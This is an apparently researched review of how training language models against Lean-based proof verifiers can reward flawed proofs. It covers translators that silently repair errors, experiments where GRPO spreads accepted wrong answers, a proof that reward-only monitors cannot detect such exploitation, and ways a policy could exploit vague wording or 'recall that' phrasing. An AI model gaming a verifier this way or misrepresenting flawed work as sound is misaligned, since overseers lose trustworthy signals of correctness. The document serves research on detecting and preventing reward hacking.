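The worked example ends differently because it rewards kinds of text rather than individual texts. When some flawed texts pass, all texts of that kind become more common, including those that fail. This is realistic if the translator's output varies between attempts, or if the policy can't tell which flawed texts will pass. The filter is a better description if the policy can learn about each text separately. A language model falls between these cases because its parameters affect all of its texts at once.

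A penalty for moving away from the original policy doesn't remove the problem. Li and colleagues recall a standard result for a penalty of strength β on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. At the optimum, the new probabilities are the old ones multiplied by e^(reward/β) and rescaled. Treating the kinds in the worked example as the choices and their acceptance rates as the rewards gives the formula for the shares, with t replaced by 1/β. The penalty therefore determines where on the path training ends. Training ends at the peak of 67% soundness if β is 0.25, but at 49% if β is about 0.083. The trainer can't tell which strength is right without measuring soundness.

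Because problems share a model's parameters, training can make errors either more or less common. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. Their verifier accepted the correct answer and one chosen wrong answer for each problem, and they varied how many problems had the same wrong answer. At the start, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. GRPO reduced this share by 10 percentage points when each problem had a different wrong answer, but raised it by 66 points when every problem had the same one. GRPO began to increase the share when about 27% of the problems had the same wrong answer.

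The reason is that a network that learns to give an answer on one problem becomes more likely to give it on others. If the answer is rejected on those problems, training on them makes it less likely again. Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network in further runs, which trained on exact averages instead of samples, and the number of problems that shared a wrong answer no longer mattered. Under simplifying assumptions, they find that an answer tends to become more common if the share of problems on which it is accepted, weighted mainly by how often the model gives it on each, is higher than the overall pass rate. This is the same comparison as the one between a_i and ā in the worked example. An error can therefore become more common early in training and less common later, when the pass rate has risen.

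This suggests that a translator's mistake on a single theorem will probably fade, while a general habit, such as correcting wrong signs, is more dangerous because it can help the model being trained earn reward on many problems. This is an extrapolation, because a shared error in the experiment was the same two-digit answer each time, while proofs with sign errors can look completely different from one another.

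### How a small neural policy learned accepted errors

Moya and colleagues developed a more general theory of when training on a faulty verifier lowers correctness. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response. Let p be the acceptance rate and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Correctness is then p(1 − q), and it falls when

p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt.

The right side is the gain from accepting more responses, and the left side is the loss from a growing share of wrong responses among those accepted. If p is 2/3 and q is 0.3, a one-point rise in acceptance adds 0.7 points of correctness, and a one-point rise in q removes about 0.67 points. The share of accepted responses that are wrong can therefore grow for a while as correctness improves, as it does early in the worked example.

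Whether q grows depends on how the parameters connect the different responses. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which the parameters have to move to make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses more likely. Moya and colleagues prove that q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The first term, leakage, is positive if learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also favors wrongly accepted responses over correct ones. Suppose rejected proofs tend to be untidy, correct proofs fairly tidy, and wrongly accepted proofs the tidiest. A policy that learns to write tidily then moves toward the wrongly accepted ones. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It grows with q because wrong responses contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted ones.

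They tested the theory on an artificial task with eight problems. Each problem had 16 correct responses, 16 wrong responses that the verifier accepted and 16 responses that it rejected. Four numbers described each response, and a neural network with 16 hidden units turned them into a score that determined its probability. Correct and wrongly accepted responses earned the same reward, so the wrong ones had no advantage in acceptance. Acceptance always started at two thirds, and the researchers compared starting values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for q. The results are averages over ten runs for each value:

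| Starting share of accepted responses that were wrong | Correctness at the start | What happened as acceptance rose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | Correctness rose throughout |
| 0.3 | 47% | Correctness rose, then fell |
| 0.5 | 33% | Correctness fell from the start |

A simpler policy without a hidden layer showed the same pattern, which its starting values help explain. Leakage was −1 in all three cases and worked against the wrong responses. Hack bias was 4q, or 0.4, 1.2 and 2.0, so the sum was negative only for the lowest starting share. For a starting share of 0.3, the sum was barely positive, so at first rising acceptance outweighed the shift toward wrong responses.

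The rejected responses also mattered. In another test with the simpler policy, Moya and colleagues kept the starting share at 0.3 and changed only the features of the rejected responses. Correctness rose briefly and then began to fall with leakage at +1, but rose throughout with leakage at −3. Two translators that accept the same texts in the same proportions could therefore lead to different results if the policies start with different kinds of failed proofs.

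These experiments weaken the claim that flawed texts have to pass more often than sound ones. An equal pass rate can be enough if flawed texts are already common or the policy's parameters happen to favor them. But the researchers chose the features of every response, so the experiments can't show how often a real translator creates these conditions.

Their language-model experiment also set up the error deliberately. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table, and the verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with an error somewhere before a correct last pair, so copying the hint was an easy way to pass. After initial training on examples that included copied hints, the model answered correctly 30.5% of the time and gave a wrong answer that passed 39.1% of the time. After 20 rounds of GRPO, with 320 responses in total, the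 verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Correctness fell in all five runs. The experiment shows how quickly training can spread an accepted error that is already common, but it doesn't test whether a policy would find one on its own.

### What the reward data can't reveal

Moya and colleagues also prove that rewards alone can't show whether exploitation is happening. Suppose two worlds have the same policy and verifier, but every accepted response is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Training depends on the rewards, not on whether the responses are correct, so with the same random choices it produces the same responses, updates and records in both worlds. A monitor that uses only those records must reach the same conclusion in both, so it will be wrong in one of them.

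Even if a monitor knows that some accepted responses are wrong, it can't reliably tell which ones, and more of the same data doesn't help. Swapping the labels makes every accepted response that was correct in the first world wrong in the second, and vice versa. For any accepted response, a monitor then has at least a 50% chance of error in one of the two worlds. Automatic corrections based only on the rewards also fail, because an update that suppresses wrong responses in the first world suppresses correct ones in the second.

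The proof doesn't apply if the monitor has other information about which responses are correct. In a loop with a translator, a mathematician can provide it by reading the prose or comparing it with the Lean code. Measurements made before training can also help. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Gandhudi, 2026) found that, in a setting where the true reward could be computed exactly, an audit of the verifier and a short pilot run predicted the type of failure.

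Moya and colleagues also used checks during training. They checked whether some of the accepted responses were actually correct, and used the wrong ones to estimate which change in the parameters would make such errors more common. They then moved the parameters the opposite way, after removing the part of the correction that would have changed the acceptance rate. Starting from the same initial model as the GRPO runs, with 30.5% correctness, this method reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted response. Checking a random quarter of them, about 72 per run, still gave 95.2%. A simpler correction without the adjustment for acceptance did about as well in the end, so most of the benefit seems to come from the checks themselves. In this task, a program could provide perfect labels with almost no effort, but for written proofs, a qualified person would have to read each one and decide whether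 the argument works.

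## Charitable translation

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided in advance which wrong answers the verifier would accept. A real translator's errors come instead from its training data, its instructions and the software around it, all of which favor repairing a flawed proof over translating it as written.

### Why translators repair text

Developers train translators on pairs of prose and Lean code. These pairs are scarce, so developers often have a language model describe existing Lean code in English. The code compiles, so the English normally describes a correct proof. A translator trained only on these pairs gets no examples of a wrong proof matched with Lean code that contains the same mistake. Gui and colleagues suggest that models trained on well-formed proofs learn to write whatever fits the theorem and the rest of the argument, even where the given text differs.

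The instructions have a similar effect. Gui and colleagues prompt the model for "correct Lean 4 formalizations" and tell it to make sure the result compiles, but a faithful translation of a proof with a false step normally does not compile.

Many systems also run Lean on the code and retry the translation if it fails. This helps with correct proofs. ProofBridge, a small translator, produced code that compiled for 38% of miniF2F proofs with one attempt each, and for 87% with eight. But if a proof is wrong, extra attempts mainly give the translator more chances to depart from it.

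Many translators also start out as theorem provers. Training rewards a prover for finishing a proof of a given formal statement, whether or not the proof follows a written argument. The prover therefore learns to find steps that work, which is the same skill that charitable translation requires.

### Changing one detail

To measure how often translators repair text, Gui and colleagues made 2,637 small edits to problems and solutions from miniF2F and MATH-500. In some texts they changed one number, by 1 to 3 if it was 10 or less. In others they reversed a symbol, such as turning ≤ into ≥ or + into −. In the rest they deleted the justification for a step but kept its result. They confirmed with a script that each edited text differed from the original in only one place.

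Seven models translated each edited text once. Only two, ProofBridge and ProofFlow, were specialized proof translators. Four were theorem provers prompted to translate, and the other was Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the Lean code kept the edit, reverted to the original, or did neither. The percentages below exclude outputs that did neither, and average the results across the two problem sets and, where both apply, across number and symbol edits.

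| Model | Kept edits in the proof | Kept edits in the statement | Left a deleted justification missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B | 6% | 80% | 51% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 5% | 69% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 8% | 64% | 30% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 7% | 59% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 22% | 29% |
| ProofBridge | 42% | 72% | 21% |
| ProofFlow | 26% | 56% | 31% |

On average, the four provers and Gemini kept 6.3% of the number and symbol edits in proofs. The specialized translators, ProofBridge and ProofFlow, kept 41.8% and 26.1%, but still reverted more than half of the edits. In one MATH-500 solution, the researchers changed "Rewrite 4 as 2²" to "Rewrite 4 as 5²", and ProofBridge's code still had 4 = 2².

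These percentages cover only the outputs in which the judge could find the edited detail. For Gemini, that was about a quarter of the outputs for number and symbol edits in proofs. In many of the other outputs, an automatic tactic such as `norm_num`, which does calculations, finished the proof without writing the detail out. Of all 1,274 proofs with a changed number or symbol, ProofBridge and ProofFlow each kept the edit in 254 (20%), and the other five models kept it in 2% on average. If the code passes, a reward based on Lean is the same whether the translation corrected the mistake or omitted it.

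The labels seem reliable, since one of the researchers checked 150 of them by hand and found only two that might be wrong. The prompt is a bigger concern, because telling a model to make its code compile encourages it to correct errors. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding a model for preserving errors and gaps might improve the results. An instruction alone may not be enough, since *LeanSide* repaired students' mistakes despite being told to keep them.

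The translators ranked differently when justifications were deleted from the proofs. Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B appears to have done best, but about two thirds of its outputs that counted as faithful contained no proof. Without those, it left the gap open in 13% of cases on miniF2F and 40% on MATH-500. ProofBridge was the best at keeping a changed number or symbol but among the worst at leaving a gap open, with a rate of 14% on miniF2F against 29% for ProofFlow. Keeping changes and leaving gaps open therefore seem to be separate skills.

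Every model kept edits to the statement more often than edits to the proof. Gui and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to write a proof that fits the statement. An edited proof step conflicts with the statement and the surrounding text, but an edited statement changes the goal that the proof has to fit. Gemini still restored the original statement in 73% to 86% of the cases where the judge could tell. It may have memorized these public problems or worked out what the statements should be. In a loop where the policy's text determines the theorem, a translator that did this could replace a wrong claim with a correct one, and the policy could then be rewarded for the wrong claim.

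### Whether the altered proofs still compile

A repair can earn a reward only if it compiles. Gui and colleagues reported compilation rates for translations of the original proofs and of nearly the same set of proofs with one number changed in each. The wrong number made almost no difference to how often translations by Gemini and ProofBridge compiled. On MATH-500, Gemini's rate was 58.0% for the original proofs and 57.9% for the altered ones. On miniF2F, it rose from 46.3% to 48.5%.

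These figures only approximate the rates of false acceptance, because the compilation check allowed `sorry`, the models wrote their own formal statements, and some changed numbers may have left the proof valid. Still, the comparison suggests that altered proofs would pass about as often as correct ones. That is weaker than the premise that flawed texts pass more often, but in the experiments by Moya and colleagues, training sometimes lowered correctness even when the rates were equal.

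A second language model, used as a judge, didn't reliably catch the mismatch. For 17.0% of the miniF2F proofs with a changed number, Gemini's code compiled and the judge approved both its statement and its proof as matching the altered text, compared with 17.2% for the original proofs. That 17.0% is about 41 outputs, but only three of Gemini's outputs for the altered proofs were labeled as keeping the changed number. The judge may have approved the others because its instructions let an automatic tactic stand for a written step.

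### A wrong factorization and a missing basis

The cubic example from Bastounis and colleagues shows in detail how a mistake disappears in translation. A faithful translation of the wrong proof, which factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², would begin like this:

```
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h1 : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) * (x + 1)^2 := by ring
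```

The tactic `ring` checks algebraic identities, and it fails here because the two sides differ by 2(1 − x²). The proof's next claim, that both factors are nonnegative, is false as well, since x − 1 is negative whenever x < 1. Moving the square to the other factor fixes both problems:

```
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h1 : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
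  rw [h1]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The last line uses the fact that a square times a nonnegative number is nonnegative, and `linarith` derives x + 1 ≥ 0 from the assumption. GPT-6 Astra made the same correction when it translated the wrong proof. The corrected version still resembles the prose, with a factorization followed by a remark about signs, so a hurried reader could easily take it for a faithful translation.

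In their example about the trace of A², the translator leaves out part of the argument instead of correcting it. The written proof changes to a basis in which A is diagonal, with entries λ_1, …, λ_n. This reduces the trace, which is the sum of a_ij a_ji over all i and j, to λ_1² + … + λ_n². The Lean proof keeps the original matrix and uses a_ji = a_ij to turn every term into a square.

Suppose a policy adds to this correct proof the claim that the λ_i are never negative. The one-by-one matrix with entry −1 is a counterexample. The Lean proof doesn't mention the λ_i, so it would still be valid, and the flawed text could earn a full reward. Someone checking the Lean code for an error that the translator had corrected would find nothing, because no line corresponds to the false claim.

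A translator can also depart from a text because a different method is convenient. In the Navier–Stokes lemma with the extra derivative, the written proof uses four additional derivatives to make an infinite series converge. The Lean proof uses a general bound that it establishes elsewhere, which requires a fifth. Bastounis and colleagues attribute the weaker estimate to this difference in method.

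### Invalid steps that become true theorems

Lean can detect some repairs without a language model as judge. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) took 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions that human experts had marked as free of errors. GPT-5.2 made a small change to each step, intended to make it false. A translator then stated the altered step as a Lean theorem without a proof, and a separate neural prover tried to prove the theorem or its negation. If the theorem is provable, the translator has turned an invalid step into a true statement, which the researchers call *silent correction*.

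In this test, a repair counts only when Lean accepts a proof, which the labels in the edit experiment did not require. The test resembles the step-by-step checking in SAFE, where a false step translated into a provable theorem would count as verified. Some altered steps may still have been true, but three language models classified 97.8% of the changes as effective, and leaving out the rest barely affected the results.

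In one case, the researchers changed 45 to 51 in a step about a real number x with 3^x = 5. The translator Kimina kept the 51 but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumptions contradicted each other and the false claim became provable. With the original 45, Kimina had correctly made x a real number. A check that only looked for the altered number in the Lean code would have accepted the translation as faithful.

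Cornish and colleagues tested four models trained specifically to translate mathematics into Lean and four general-purpose models. All four specialized models silently corrected many steps. Goedel, the best of them at translating valid steps, also repaired the largest number of invalid ones on the three harder problem sets. When the researchers altered the steps with simple automatic rules instead of with GPT-5.2, the share of altered steps that Goedel turned into provable theorems rose by 9 to 11 percentage points on those sets. They suggest that a strong model can notice and correct such formulaic errors more easily.

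Part of Goedel's high repair rate may reflect how often it produces usable code. A translator whose output Lean can't read gets no credit for the step, but it can't silently correct the step either. Reliable translators don't have to repair as often as Goedel, though. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both general-purpose models, usually produced usable theorems but repaired far fewer invalid steps.

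### Statements that change their meaning

A translation can also replace a correct statement with an easier one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) uses the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. For a function f on a set K of real numbers, this means that some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. If the translator swaps the order of the quantifiers, the statement becomes that for every y in K there is some x in K with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivially true because x can be y. A policy could write nonsense about compactness and still earn a reward if the translator made this mistake.

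In their experiments, an unnamed translator changed the meaning of 19.4% of statements. They reduced this to 10.3% by generating four translations of each statement and choosing among them with a new test. For this test, a language model writes statements that should or should not follow from the original, and Lean's automatic tactics check whether they follow from the translation. If the test finds a mismatch, it can send an example back to the translator.

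These figures come from a workshop paper and need some caution. Its abstract and results table differ on which simpler test caught 41.2% of the changed statements. The 19.4% also isn't a rate of charitable translation, because some changes turn a true statement into a false one, which would deny a sound text its reward.

The same example shows that ordinary reading involves some charity. Mohammad and Sheikh count a translation as faithful if it adds the assumption that K is not empty. The English sentence omits this assumption, but the theorem is false without it, since the empty set is compact and has no point where a maximum could occur. A mathematician would supply the assumption without thinking. A translator that never repaired anything would reject a lot of good mathematics.

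### Designs that keep the structure of a proof

If a translator has to write every step of the prose as a separate Lean claim, it can't skip a false step by proving the theorem another way. ProofFlow follows this idea by building a graph of how the steps depend on each other, turning the intermediate steps into lemmas, and trying to prove the theorem using those lemmas.

In the edit experiment, ProofFlow's compilation rate fell from 26.6% to 17.4% on miniF2F when a number in the proof changed, and from 27.4% to 19.6% on MATH-500. No other model lost more than five percentage points on both sets. A useful reward requires this kind of difference, which suggests that separate lemmas preserve some errors for Lean to reject. But ProofFlow reverted about three quarters of the edits that the judge could identify. The graph determines where a lemma belongs, but the model that writes the lemma can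 still correct it. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* adds that ProofFlow doesn't check whether the proof of each step uses the premises that the graph assigns to it.

That paper introduces a stricter system, PISTIS, to enforce its requirement that every assertion in the prose appear in the formal proof. A language-model agent first writes each assertion in Lean, with `sorry` in place of its proof. A person or another language model checks that the Lean assertions match the prose and sends back any that don't. Once they all match, the agent searches for proofs, splitting difficult assertions into smaller lemmas. Scripts check that it hasn't changed the approved assertions.

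PISTIS can also try to prove that an assertion is false. An AI-written proof about isosceles triangles included the false claim that a certain angle was a right angle. PISTIS kept the claim and refuted it, while a charitable translator might have replaced it with something true. PISTIS was also applied to the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*, and in 73% of comparisons, reviewers thought its proof represented the textbook better than an earlier formalization did.

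This approach catches a changed assertion only if the person or model approving the Lean version notices the change. If a language model does the checking, the reward again depends on a learned judgment. The approach protects less against a missing justification, because the proof search is designed to fill in what Euclid left out. The search can flag a gap that it fails to close, but it may supply a deleted argument that is easy enough to find. The paper doesn't report how often PISTIS repairs proofs with deliberate errors, which rules out a direct comparison with ProofFlow on this point.

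Another obstacle is the cost of the proof search, which was about $15.60 per completed proof in a test on 15 propositions. At that price, checking eight answers to each of 1,000 problems would cost about $125,000, and a training run may go through its problems several times. PISTIS also works only in a formal system for Euclidean geometry. It currently seems more useful for auditing a small sample of accepted proofs than for computing every reward.

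### Whether stronger translators repair more

One might expect charitable translation to increase with ability, because a better prover can fill larger gaps and work around more errors. Goedel's results in *FaithformBench* fit this expectation. The results for statement edits do too: Gemini, the strongest model overall, reverted them most often, and the smallest Kimina model least often.

ProofBridge, by contrast, translated better and repaired less than the model it was trained from. Gui and colleagues trained their version of ProofBridge from Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B, using examples of translated proofs, so the two models have the same size and origin. On the original miniF2F texts, the share of translations that compiled and matched the prose rose from 9.4% to 21.3%. The share of number and symbol edits in proofs that the model kept rose from about 6% to 42%. ProofBridge was still poor at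 leaving gaps open.

Results for Gemini 3.1 Pro conflict. It usually restored the original text in the edit experiment, but Cornish and colleagues found it among the most faithful models. Their task required only a theorem, without a proof, so there was less to gain from making a false claim provable. The task also used isolated steps instead of complete, well-known problems that Gemini might have recognized. Either difference could explain the conflict, and neither study tests them separately.

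Whether stronger translators are more charitable is an open question, partly because "stronger" can mean better at proving or better at reproducing what a text says. To answer it, researchers would need to compare models that differ in only one of these abilities. They would give each model the same flawed proofs and the same instructions, then count how many of its translations pass Lean.

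## Vague and ambiguous prose

A translator can also make a poor argument pass without correcting it. If a step is vague or ambiguous, the translator must choose an exact meaning for it, and that choice can determine whether Lean accepts the code.

### A loose word and an unclear fraction

A step is *vague* if it commits to little. Suppose a proof about natural numbers contains the step "n² + n is roughly n²". A translator could turn it into either of these Lean propositions:

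```
∃ C : ℕ, ∀ n : ℕ, n^2 + n ≤ C * n^2
∃ C : ℕ, ∀ n : ℕ, n^2 + n ≤ n^2 + C
```

If "roughly" means that the two sides differ by at most a constant factor, the claim is true with C = 2. If it means that they differ by at most a constant amount, the claim is false, because the difference is n. The writer may never have decided between the two meanings.

A step is *ambiguous* if it has several exact readings. "For x ≥ 1, 1/2x ≤ 1/2" could mean either of the following:

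```
∀ x : ℝ, 1 ≤ x → 1 / (2 * x) ≤ 1 / 2
∀ x : ℝ, 1 ≤ x → (1 / 2) * x ≤ 1 / 2
```

The first is true, and the second fails at x = 2. Here the writer presumably meant one of the two and could say which.

Standard notation can be ambiguous too. Ma (2026) lists six formal readings of an ordinary integral sign in the teaching notes *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements*, including the Riemann integral, the Lebesgue integral and a statement about antiderivatives. The Riemann and Lebesgue readings agree for a continuous function on a closed interval but can differ elsewhere. For example, the integral of sin(x)/x from 0 to infinity is π/2 as a limit over longer and longer intervals, but the function has no Lebesgue integral on that range, and mathlib's standard integral has the value 0 in such cases. A translator that used mathlib's standard integral would make the correct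 answer unprovable and the wrong answer 0 provable.

### Why the best reading counts

A faithful translator would look for the reading the writer intended and decline to translate a step that had no intended reading. A translator that searches for code that passes in effect selects a reading because it is provable. If a step has three plausible readings, only one of which is provable, and the translator picks a reading at random on each attempt, a single attempt passes a third of the time. With four attempts, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80%. The reward therefore depends on the reading that is easiest to prove.

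Choosing a convenient reading is harder to detect than repairing an error. In the cubic example, someone comparing the prose with the Lean code could see that the square had moved to the other factor. But "n² + n is roughly n²" is consistent with the first proposition above, so a judge might reasonably call the translation faithful. The judge would find the problem only by checking whether the rest of the argument works with that reading.

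Lean tests this to some extent if one file contains the whole proof. Suppose the next step replaces n² + n with n² and claims that this changes a result by at most a constant. The provable proposition is too weak to support that claim, so the file fails unless the prover can prove the claim another way. Vagueness therefore helps the policy most if the prover is strong enough to do without the vague step, or if the system checks each step separately.

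Separate checks also let the translator switch readings halfway through. Here is a false proof that every x ≥ 1 is at most 1:

1. For x ≥ 1, 1/2x ≤ 1/2.
2. The number x is twice 1/2x.
3. Therefore x ≤ 1.

Step 1 is true if 1/2x means 1/(2x), and step 2 is true if it means half of x. If the translator uses "half of x" throughout step 3, the assumptions become x/2 ≤ 1/2 and x = 2(x/2), and x ≤ 1 follows. A system that writes a separate theorem for each step, as SAFE does, could prove all three. A single Lean file would expose the change in meaning, because step 3 would have to use the inequality proved in step 1.

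### Ambiguity in students' proofs

The tutoring system in *LeanSide* has to deal with such prose all the time. Students in a linear algebra course write proofs in their own words, and the system translates them into Lean, checks them and returns feedback in English. Before it writes any Lean, a language model tries to resolve three types of ambiguity:

- *Referential ambiguity* concerns what a term refers to, such as "it" after a sentence about two matrices.
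- *Action-type ambiguity* concerns whether a sentence asserts something that needs proof or declares something, such as a new variable, the goal or a known fact.
- *Antecedent-consequent-evidence ambiguity* concerns what a claim follows from, what exactly it claims and what justifies it. One student used "Hence" twice in a step, and the first "Hence" referred to earlier reasoning instead of the step just before it.

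The model also divides the proof into small units, each with one antecedent, one consequent and its evidence. A second module writes a Lean statement for each assertion, with `sorry` in place of the proof. A third tries to prove these statements and, if it proves them all, checks whether together they prove the theorem. Another language model then translates the Lean statements back into English without access to the student's text, so the student can compare the two versions.

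The system writes each statement before it looks for a proof, so it has less opportunity to choose a reading because it is provable. When it retries at that stage, it selects for statements that compile in Lean, whether or not they are true. A translator that revises statements and proofs together until Lean accepts them would probably depart from vague text more often.

Even with this design, experts judged that 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect steps were translated unfaithfully. Apart from the twelve repaired slips, the main cause was prose that was vague, ambiguous, trivial or not really a claim, which the system turned into a stronger claim than the student seemed to mean. *LeanSide* doesn't count these cases separately, but after subtracting the slips, they make up at most 10 of the 117 incorrect steps (9%) and at most 2% of the correct ones.

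One student had to study the largest value of xᵀAx over unit vectors x orthogonal to a given eigenvector of A. The student wrote that each eigenvalue receives some weight and that it is best to put more weight on the largest, which was a promising idea but not a precise argument. The system returned exact propositions about the weights, including the constraint that normalizes them, and the student found that these made the proof more robust. That is a good outcome for a tutor, but in a training loop the policy would receive only the reward. If the propositions were provable, the policy would be rewarded for precision it had not supplied and would have no incentive to become more precise.

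A step can also pass for a reason that has little to do with what the writer meant. One student found that a verified step was true only because both sides equaled 0. Another found that the prover had used the proof's final conclusion to prove one of the steps leading to it. Both discovered this from comments in the Lean code, which most students in the study did not find useful.

In one case, the system accepted an incorrect step because it had classified the sentence as repeating a known fact, and it does not check such sentences. This action-type error suggests a habit that a policy could easily learn. If "recall that" makes a translator treat a claim as background, training could reward the policy for introducing unproved claims that way.

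### How hard resolving ambiguity can be

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, but they use the word in a different sense from *LeanSide*. For them, a text is ambiguous if it refers to an object that may not exist, like the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution. Their theorem extends that example to a whole family of texts. Let p_0, p_1, p_2 and so on be a computer-generated list of all polynomials with integer coefficients in k + 1 variables. Text number e defines n_e as the smallest natural number n for which

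p_e(n, x_1, …, x_k) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x_1, …, x_k. It then makes an elementary claim about a fraction built from n_e. The claim makes sense only if n_e exists.

According to the theorem, if k is at least 9, no algorithm can decide for every e whether n_e exists, even with an oracle for the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program eventually stops on a given input.

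The proof uses the fact that polynomial equations can encode computations. There is a polynomial q(e, n, x_1, …, x_9) such that q = 0 has a solution exactly when program e stops on input n. So a smallest n without a solution exists exactly when program e runs forever on at least one input. A halting oracle can check whether the program stops on one input at a time, but if the program stops on every input, the search for a counterexample never ends. Bastounis and colleagues then add more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition, producing versions at every higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy, a standard ranking of undecidable problems. From this they claim informally that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem, where "any" means any problem with a finite rank in that hierarchy.

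The result assumes a translator that must always respond, either with a faithful translation or with a correct verdict that none exists. A translator used for a reward can decline to respond, or it can require the text to prove that the object exists. Lean's `Nat.find` returns the smallest natural number with a given property, but it takes a proof that such a number exists as an input. If the translator used `Nat.find` instead of the function that returns 0 for an empty set, the code could not pass without that proof. Lean can check such a proof, even though no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a number exists. However, some sound texts would earn no reward because the prover failed to fill in an existence proof that the writer had considered obvious.

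The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that every algorithm must fail on some case in the family, but not how often a translator would fail on the proofs that students, mathematicians or language models write. The hard cases encode arbitrary programs, whereas a typical proof refers to something like the smallest prime factor of an integer greater than 1, which can be proved to exist in one line. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, but programmers regularly prove that particular programs do. In *LeanSide*, the experts found only 4 of 1,159 steps too ambiguous to judge. The steps came from homework-style problems with a grading rubric. Research papers may well be harder, but that would have to be measured.

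The reported response to the paper concerns its Navier–Stokes example, not the theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI considers it possible that its models produced two distinct proofs, one in prose and one in Lean. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code reflects a solution. Neither comment is about how often a translator can determine what ordinary text means.

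### Whether vagueness pays

Vague prose may also fail more often, because a translator has to fill in whatever the writer left out and may do so wrongly. In *LeanSide*, a student could write P = UΣV without giving the dimensions of the three matrices, and the system might then declare them as real numbers, causing a correct step to fail. Of the 56 fully correct proofs in the study, the system marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete. When students suspected that the system was at fault, some submitted the same proof again and others added detail. A policy can't diagnose the translator in this way, but if added detail raises the acceptance rate, training will push the policy to add it too.

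*LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026), an earlier tutor from some of the same researchers, penalizes untranslatable text even more severely. It translates a proof one step at a time, and if Lean reports anything worse than an unfinished goal, it treats the student's step as wrong, even though the translator may have caused the error. Using a small OpenAI model, it correctly translated 32.9% of the steps in elementary arithmetic proofs, and 56.8% when it also had a reference proof. A reward that worked this way would favor policies that avoid wording the translator can't handle.

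But the proofs in that test were not especially vague, since Patel and colleagues wrote each step to correspond to a single Lean tactic. The translator still failed on many of the steps, so a weak translator penalizes explicit prose too. Better models may remove the penalty on vague prose but not its advantage. *LeanSide* expects stronger models to reject fewer correct steps, but to reduce unfaithful translation only slightly, if at all.

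To find out which effect is larger, researchers could write several versions of the same proof and measure how often each one passes. The cubic example would have these three:

- an explicit correct version, with the factorization (x − 1)²(x + 1);
- an explicit wrong version, with the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)²;
- a vague version: "Factoring p shows that it is nonnegative for x ≥ −1."

The vague version is the same whether the writer had the correct factorization in mind, a wrong one or none. Each version should go through the translator many times, with as many retries as the training loop allows.

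Suppose the correct version passes 50% of the time, the vague one 30% and the wrong one 5%. On problems that the policy can solve, explicit correct proofs pass most often, so training favors them. On problems that it can't solve, it can write only vague or wrong proofs, and the vague ones pass six times as often. Training would then teach the policy to be vague only on the problems it can't solve. An average over all problems could hide this, so the researchers would need to report the two groups separately. The reward would discourage vagueness on all problems if vague proofs passed less often than wrong ones, and encourage it on all problems if they passed more often than correct ones.

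The deletion test by Gui and colleagues is similar to this experiment, but it removed the reason for a step and left an exact claim in place. A new test could also compare two translators built from the same model, one that must finalize each statement before trying to prove it and one that can revise both the statement and the proof until Lean accepts the code. The difference in how often they accept vague proofs would show how much of the effect comes from the translator choosing whichever reading it can prove.

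## Prose shaped to the translator's habits

A correct and precise proof can still go unrewarded because of its wording. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) notes that two informal texts can have the same formalization if they describe the same state of affairs. An ideal translator would treat two such texts alike. If a real translator passes one of them more often, training favors the wording of that text.

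A policy can adapt its prose to the translator without any loss of correctness. Once it has mastered a problem, only wording and luck determine which of its answers are rewarded. Suppose it always gives the same correct argument, half the time as a paragraph and half the time as a numbered list, and the translator turns 20% of the paragraphs and 30% of the lists into passing code. Lists then receive more of the rewards, so GRPO makes them more common, and acceptance rises from 25% toward 30% while soundness stays at 100%.

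### The same proofs in five styles

To see how much wording matters, Gui and colleagues had two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5, paraphrase 744 problems and their proofs. Each model wrote one free paraphrase and one numbered list of steps, making five styles including the original. They told the models not to add, remove, reorder or correct anything. In a scripted check, 96.4% of the paraphrases kept every number and symbol, and the rest differed only in formatting.

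The table gives the percentage of translations that compiled and that a language-model judge found to match both the statement and the proof.

| Model | miniF2F, original | miniF2F, four paraphrases | MATH-500, original | MATH-500, four paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B | 9.4 | 8.6–11.5 | 6.6 | 6.8–9.6 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 19.3 | 16.0–19.7 | 19.8 | 16.4–19.0 |
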